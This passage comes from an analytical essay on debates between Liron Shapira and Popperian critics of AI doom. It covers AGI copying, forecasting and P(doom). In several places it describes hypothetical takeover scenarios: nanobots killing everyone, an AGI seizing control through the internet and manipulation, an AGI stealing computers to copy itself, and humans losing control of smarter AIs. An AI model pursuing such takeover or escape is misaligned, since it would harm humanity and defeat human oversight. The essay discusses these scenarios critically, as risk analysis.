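Lumpenspace made a related objection to Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, in which an AI secretly builds microscopic robots that kill everyone at the same moment. He said the robots would have to know where people are, communicate, move and draw power, and that no amount of intelligence removes the limits on these. When Shapira compared him to a regional chess master lecturing Carlsen on strategy, Lumpenspace answered that Carlsen can't move through check either. Shapira conceded that killing everyone in the same second would be tricky and suggested a week instead.

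Lumpenspace made the stronger case on that scenario. He also said more than once that he wasn't claiming physics would save humanity. Shapira fell back on the claim that a superintelligence could take control with the technology of 2026, mostly by using the internet well and understanding people's psychology. Speed would help most with that plan because it involves far fewer slow experiments, although persuading people would still take as long as they need to read, talk and make up their minds.

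### What copying adds

Training a human expert takes decades, and the expert's knowledge is lost when they die. A copy of a program is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Ten thousand copies of the imaginary AGI, each 100 times as fast as a person, would do a million person-years of thinking every year.

That is still far less than eight billion people do, and it would take 80 million copies to match them. But most human thinking goes into other things. A million would overwhelm the few thousand people who might be defending a particular network or investigating a particular fraud. Elon Musk expects AI to surpass humanity overall as well. Play Podcasts reports that in February 2026 he predicted humans would soon have only 1% of the combined intelligence of people and AI and couldn't expect to stay in charge for long. He proposed building AIs that naturally favour human flourishing,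 a plan Shapira called dangerously flimsy.

Copying also weakens the argument that an AGI would keep humans alive as collaborators. One more human researcher would add about a millionth to the thinking of those 10,000 copies. A Deutschian can reply that identical copies share the same blind spots, so an outsider's criticism is worth more than that fraction. This gives the AGI a good reason to consult some people, but a much weaker reason to leave all of them alive or in charge of anything.

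The third part of the Deutschian case is that a bad AGI, like a bad person, would face a whole civilisation that also creates knowledge. Deutsch's estimate of how rarely children grow up to be dangerous implies that at most about 80 such people are alive today. Civilisation copes with that many, but they are scattered, mostly don't cooperate, and can't copy themselves. A dangerous AGI might make 10,000 copies of itself within a week, all starting with the same aims.

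Deutsch expects that an AGI would have to buy a computer for each copy of itself. That would slow down an AGI that obeys the law, but one willing to steal could break into computers that other people have already bought.

The estimate also depends on the failures being independent. Millions of different families raise children, so one family's mistakes stay in that family. A laboratory that raised one AGI and copied it would reproduce any flaw from its upbringing in every copy.

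Good AGIs could make copies too, and might defend people. Lumpenspace complained that Shapira always assumes a single superintelligence, when four or five laboratories are progressing at about the same pace. A single AGI would have more difficulty overpowering several competitors. But the competitors would protect humans only if enough of them wanted to, so this defence depends on the argument about moral discovery. The good AGIs may also fall behind if some AGIs are smarter than others. According to Metacast, Shapira said in May 2025 that the most likely scenario was human-level AIs losing control of the smarter AIs that come after them.

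### Could people upgrade in time?

Deutsch's answer to all this is that people can adopt the same hardware. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, took a similar line on Shapira's podcast in January 2026, arguing, in the words of the episode's title on Play Podcasts, that "Humans & AI Can FOOM Together". ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.)

This may well be possible, but an AGI could be sped up first. It is already a program, so moving it to a faster computer is routine. A brain has to be connected to the computer or copied into it, and nobody knows how to do either well enough to make a person think 100 times faster. Learning how would take surgery, trials and years of waiting for results, which is the kind of work that Deutsch says can't be rushed. If it took ten years, the imaginary AGI would do 1,000 years of thinking in the meantime. A friendly AGI could help, but Shapira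 is worried about an unfriendly one.

If people bring an AGI up as Deutsch wants, they could try to influence it during its childhood, when it would presumably still have a lot to learn. But at 100 times human speed, 18 years of growing up would take about 66 days, leaving parents and teachers very little time to talk with it. They could gain more influence by slowing it down to their own pace, but every developer would have to agree to do the same. Otherwise, people would have the least influence on the AGIs that grew up fastest.

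Deutsch's own account of how AGI will arrive makes the timing worse. If only an idea is missing, and an ordinary computer is enough once somebody has it, there will be no long period of building special machines in which people could prepare. The world's data centres will already be there to run the AGI before human brains have been upgraded.

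## Can anyone put a probability on doom if new knowledge cannot be predicted?

Deutsch thinks nobody can forecast doom, an argument he takes from Popper. If he is right, estimates of how fast an AGI would think, or how many copies of itself it could make, are no use for forecasting it.

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history has laws from which people can foretell its next stages, as many Marxists thought they could. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", a line quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* The libertarian outlet Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

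1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies this reasoning to *AI 2027* and calls its forecasts prophecy, however mathematical they look.

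In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, as an eclipse forecast follows from the theory of orbits, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He contrasts civilisation's future with Russian roulette. The player knows how many chambers the revolver has, so he can put the odds of being shot at one in six. But what happens to civilisation depends on knowledge that people haven't yet created, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

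Popper's second step is about what people will discover, though, and people can sometimes foresee a discovery's effects without knowing its content. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. It roughly did so for decades because of inventions Moore could not have described. Popper himself accepted in the same preface that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions, and he ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

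The case for AI catastrophe is also largely a conditional claim that if developers build a superintelligence with goals nobody chose, people will probably lose control of it. New knowledge could change that, since somebody might discover how to give such a system safe goals. But if Popper's argument is right, nobody can count on that discovery.

### Where do theories come from?

Chugg and Masrani argued Popper's side in their first debate with Shapira, in November 2024. Chugg was working on a PhD in statistics and machine learning, and Masrani had done his in a Bayesian machine-learning lab while reading Popper at night. They accept Bayes' rule as a statistical tool but reject Bayesian epistemology, the view that all beliefs should carry probabilities and that people should update those probabilities on evidence.

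Shapira began by asking Chugg and Masrani for their P(doom). Chugg said any number he gave would vary from day to day and rest on a hunch he wouldn't bet on. Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. Shapira then asked whether the next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but admitted he wouldn't have said so during the Cuban missile crisis.

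Their main target was the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates in *The Precipice* a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. Ord compares these with much smaller figures for volcanoes and asteroids. Masrani said that geologists can count past eruptions, but that a figure for superintelligence is a guess presented as mathematics. He was willing to rate the strength of a belief from 1 to 10, as patients do on a medical questionnaire, as long as nobody called the answer a probability.

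Masrani asked where a Bayesian's hypotheses come from. Shapira answered with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method in which every hypothesis is a computer program that predicts what an observer will see. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. As observations come in, the method drops the programs that got them wrong and predicts by a weighted vote among the rest.

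No real computer can run this method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Shapira said that people approximate it, much as a practical chess program approximates an ideal one that searches every possible game. Chugg thought the approximation left out the interesting part, because people have only a few ideas at a time and a list of all possible programs doesn't explain how they come up with a new one. Masrani admitted that Popperians can't explain this either, and said that explaining it would be equivalent to solving AGI.

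A year later, in an October 2025 talk, *AI and philosophy of science*, Hall used this gap to argue against AI forecasters. He said they simply assume that AI will create knowledge through some version of Bayesian reasoning. He attributed this mistake to *AI 2027*, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to the accelerationists who want AI as soon as possible.

Hall is right that Bayes' rule can be used to weigh hypotheses but not to generate them. But developers train language models on text and then on tasks, and examine the results, rather than programming them to apply Bayes' rule to a list of theories. So Hall could be right about Bayesian epistemology and still be wrong about what these systems will do.

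### Hard to vary, or just short?

Deutsch's test of an explanation is whether it is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without ruining it. In Masrani's example, saying the sun rises because a god is happy is easy to vary, since six gods or an angry one would explain it just as well. Saying it rises because a round, tilted Earth is spinning is harder to vary, because changing the Earth to a cube would change the sunrise.

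Shapira thought this was Occam's razor under another name. Adding angels who push the Earth around is a mistake because it makes a theory longer without improving its predictions. Masrani objected that homeopathy probably takes fewer bits to write down than the periodic table, yet he still prefers the periodic table. Shapira replied that a fair comparison needs two theories that make the same correct predictions, and that homeopathic remedies don't work. Solomonoff induction would indeed drop a short program that kept predicting cures that didn't happen.

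Masrani also conceded that "hard to vary" is a matter of degree, and that it works well for criticising one's own ideas but is nearly useless against other people's. It is therefore poorly suited to settling an argument about doom, because each side already thinks the other's story is easier to vary.

### Why Popper preferred improbable theories

Masrani's most mathematical argument concerned what Popper called content. The content of a statement is everything that follows from it logically. Einstein's theory of gravity has more content than Newton's, because physicists can recover Newton's results from it and many others besides. If someone adds a claim B to a claim A, the content grows or stays the same, but the probability can only fall or stay the same:

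P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability of B given A is never more than 1, so the combined claim is never more probable than A alone. If A has a probability of 0.6, and B has a probability of 0.5 given A, the combined claim has a probability of 0.3. "It will rain or it won't" has a probability of 1 but conveys no information. Scientists want bold theories that rule out a great deal, so Chugg and Masrani conclude that science does not seek probable theories, and that Bayesians have its aim backwards.

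The arithmetic is correct, but Bayesians can value how informative a theory is as well as how probable it is. Evidence can also make a bold theory much more probable. If a result is certain under the bold theory but has a one in 100 chance under its rival, seeing that result multiplies the odds in favour of the bold theory by 100.

Chugg replied to this kind of reasoning that engineers launch satellites using general relativity, which they know to be false at very small scales, rather than a weighted average of theories. Shapira answered that he only needs to be more than 99% sure of the predictions that matter for the satellite. A theory can make those predictions with near certainty even if it is known to be wrong in other cases.

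The same arithmetic applies to AI risk and helps both sides. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* combines many claims, so it is far less probable than the broad claim that AI destroys humanity somehow. Showing that one scenario is unlikely therefore barely lowers the probability of the broad claim. But all the scenarios share some premises, such as that somebody builds a superintelligence and that people can't stop it. If there were ten such premises, each with a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all ten would be only about 35%.

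### Ten flips of a coin

Shapira then tried to show that the "hard to vary" criterion can favor the wrong theory. Suppose a drunk friend flips an ordinary-looking coin ten times, gets seven heads and three tails in no obvious order, and announces that this coin always gives exactly that sequence. The friend's theory is very hard to vary, while "the coin is fair" is easy to vary, since a coin weighted 60–40 or 70–30 would also fit the result. Yet nearly everyone would say the coin is fair.

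Masrani said he would flip the coin again. When Shapira asked for a verdict before the next flip, Chugg said the friend's theory was implausible, because a coin can't remember its earlier flips and nothing visible was controlling it. Shapira gave a 97% chance that the coin was fair and a 3% chance that it was some kind of magic coin. Chugg pointed out that he and Masrani were giving the same reasons as Shapira, without the number.

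The number does help, though, in working out how much another test should change someone's mind. Suppose the 3% covers trick coins that repeat a fixed sequence of ten flips, and that all 1,024 possible sequences were equally likely to be the fixed one. Then the first ten flips had a 1 in 1,024 chance on either theory, so the odds stay at 97 to 3 in favour of a fair coin. If the next ten flips repeat the sequence, a trick coin was certain to produce them, while a fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance. The odds are now about 32 to 1 in favour of a trick coin.

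Popperians and Bayesians would both run the second test, but they disagree about what anyone can say before running it. This matters for human extinction because no one could say anything afterward.

### Does a good record carry over?

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Masrani said that, without data, calculating one means multiplying made-up numbers together. Shapira offered Masrani and Chugg a bet of his $1,000 against their $10 on either candidate in the coming US presidential election, and they were willing to take it. Anyone who accepts such a bet for the money is treating the chosen candidate's chances as at least about 1%. Chugg agreed that if the $1,000 kept shrinking he would eventually refuse. He didn't mind if Shapira called the result an expected value, as long as nobody confused it with one calculated from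 data.

Shapira's best evidence was calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. He said that events given a 70% chance on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on all sorts of questions, had happened about 68% of the time. Many were one-off events, with no record of similar cases to consult.

Masrani replied that the calibration held only for questions less than five years ahead, and perhaps only for those less than a year ahead. He cited an analysis that he and Chugg link in their show notes. Shapira thought that accepting calibration even one year ahead conceded almost the whole argument. Masrani disagreed because many questions about the coming year are easy.

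Chugg looked instead at the Brier scores of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Chugg said superforecasters typically get about 0.2, which he took to mean that they are right 60–65% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster who scores 0.2 can be right anywhere from 60% to 72% of the time, depending on how their confidence varies between questions. That is clearly better than guessing, but the forecaster is still wrong on more than a quarter of questions.

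Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on P(doom), explains why even an excellent forecasting record might not carry over to predictions of extinction. Superforecasters become well calibrated on hundreds of questions that have precedents and short deadlines, and they can correct themselves along the way. Forecasts of extinction have none of these advantages. It is also unclear which past events to compare extinction with. A forecaster who classes AI catastrophe as a new technology going wrong will start from a different number than one who classes it as the loss of a species.

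A long period of safety would not settle the matter either. In a December 2023 interview, *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, Shapira defended an estimate that nuclear weapons carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 80 years is 0.99 to the power 80, or about 45%. At a tenth of that risk, it would be about 92%. So 80 years without a nuclear catastrophe favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. We have no experience of superintelligence at all, and people who disagree completely about what it would do may expect the same things until somebody builds it.

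A prediction market can't help much either, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. When Shapira said so, Masrani accused him of trusting markets until they disagreed with him. The accusation was unfair, because Shapira's reason applies to any bet on the end of the world, whatever its price. But for the same reason, the markets' good record lends little support to his 50%. Chugg and Masrani have a similar problem, since their show notes also cite superforecasters' estimate of about 1%. If such numbers mean nothing, neither estimate is a reason to worry more or less.

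### Can people decide without a number?

Shapira also argues that decisions force people to use probabilities. In the 2023 interview he gave his P(doom) as 50% by 2040 and said that anyone could read it as 10–90%. He imagines several futures, including one in which countries cooperate to stop AI and one in which they race ahead, and he has to weigh them to decide how to act. To people who say he made the number up, he replies that 0.01% would obviously be too low. If they agree, they already have a rough range in mind.

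The Cosmos Institute essay objects that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and spend more when they see particular warning signs.

In 2026 Shapira made a more modest defence of P(doom), in reply to a critic who had called it a dumb meme. He granted that if most people were between 10% and 90%, arguing about 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests reject the question or give an answer such as 0.1%. He said the answer might contain only about one bit of information, but an important one. His example was a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, which he thought became much clearer once Tegmark had given a figure of over 90% and Ball one of under 0.1%.

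Such a rough answer can be enough to decide whether to take a precaution. If a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost 1% of the value the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking when the risk is above 2%. Anyone who puts the risk between 10% and 90% should therefore support it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should not.

Deutschians can reply that the harm from slowing AI down is also unknown. A slowdown might delay a discovery that would have saved people from some other disaster, and nobody can put a number on a discovery that hasn't happened. This is a good objection to precise calculations, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to take the precaution.

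### Predicting the winner without the moves

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky answered the claim that nobody can predict a superior mind. He wrote that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but could predict that Kasparov would win. The same is true of a strong chess program, and Shapira's idea of outcome steering depends on this kind of prediction. If someone is good at reaching a goal, observers who know the goal can often predict the result even if every step surprises them.

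The best Deutschian reply is that chess has fixed rules and a fixed definition of winning. In the real world, the weaker side can invent a new move or change what the contest is about. In 1965 the United States had far more firepower than North Vietnam, and an analyst who treated the war as a chess game would have picked the wrong winner. AGI also has no record of fighting humanity comparable to Kasparov's long record against other grandmasters.

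This makes a forecast of AI victory less certain than a forecast about chess, but it doesn't make a human victory likely, because the AGI could invent new moves too. If it thought 100 times as fast as people, it would probably invent more of them.

### Unpredictable in both directions

If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that things will go well either. Hall wrote in the description of an earlier episode of his podcast that people's attitude to prediction and prophecy sometimes divides optimists from pessimists. But optimists also make forecasts. The reader who gave up on AI safety arguments calls *AI 2027* prophecy, then predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. Those outcomes also depend on discoveries nobody has made. Masrani wouldn't give a probability of collapse, but when Shapira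 pressed him, he said he didn't think one would happen.

Deutsch himself has a better reply, because his optimism isn't a forecast. He traces evils to a lack of knowledge, so he thinks people can in principle overcome any of them and should act as though success depends on what they do. This is consistent with his view that humanity may die out. Such optimism is a reason to work on the problem of AI, as Shapira also wants, but not a reason to worry less about it.

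The same goes for an AGI's good conduct, which is as hard to predict as the rest of its thinking. A Deutschian can answer that we trust strangers every day without predicting their thoughts, because we understand how upbringing, laws and criticism keep most people decent. Deutsch himself makes this kind of forecast about minds he considers creative when he estimates how few children grow up to be dangerous.

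That estimate draws on experience with billions of children, and we have no experience with AGIs. A Deutschian who applies it to AGIs is choosing a comparison, as the forecasters in the Cosmos Institute essay have to. Shapira could choose a different one, such as what happened to many weaker societies when stronger ones arrived. Popper's argument gives no reason to prefer the more reassuring comparison with children.
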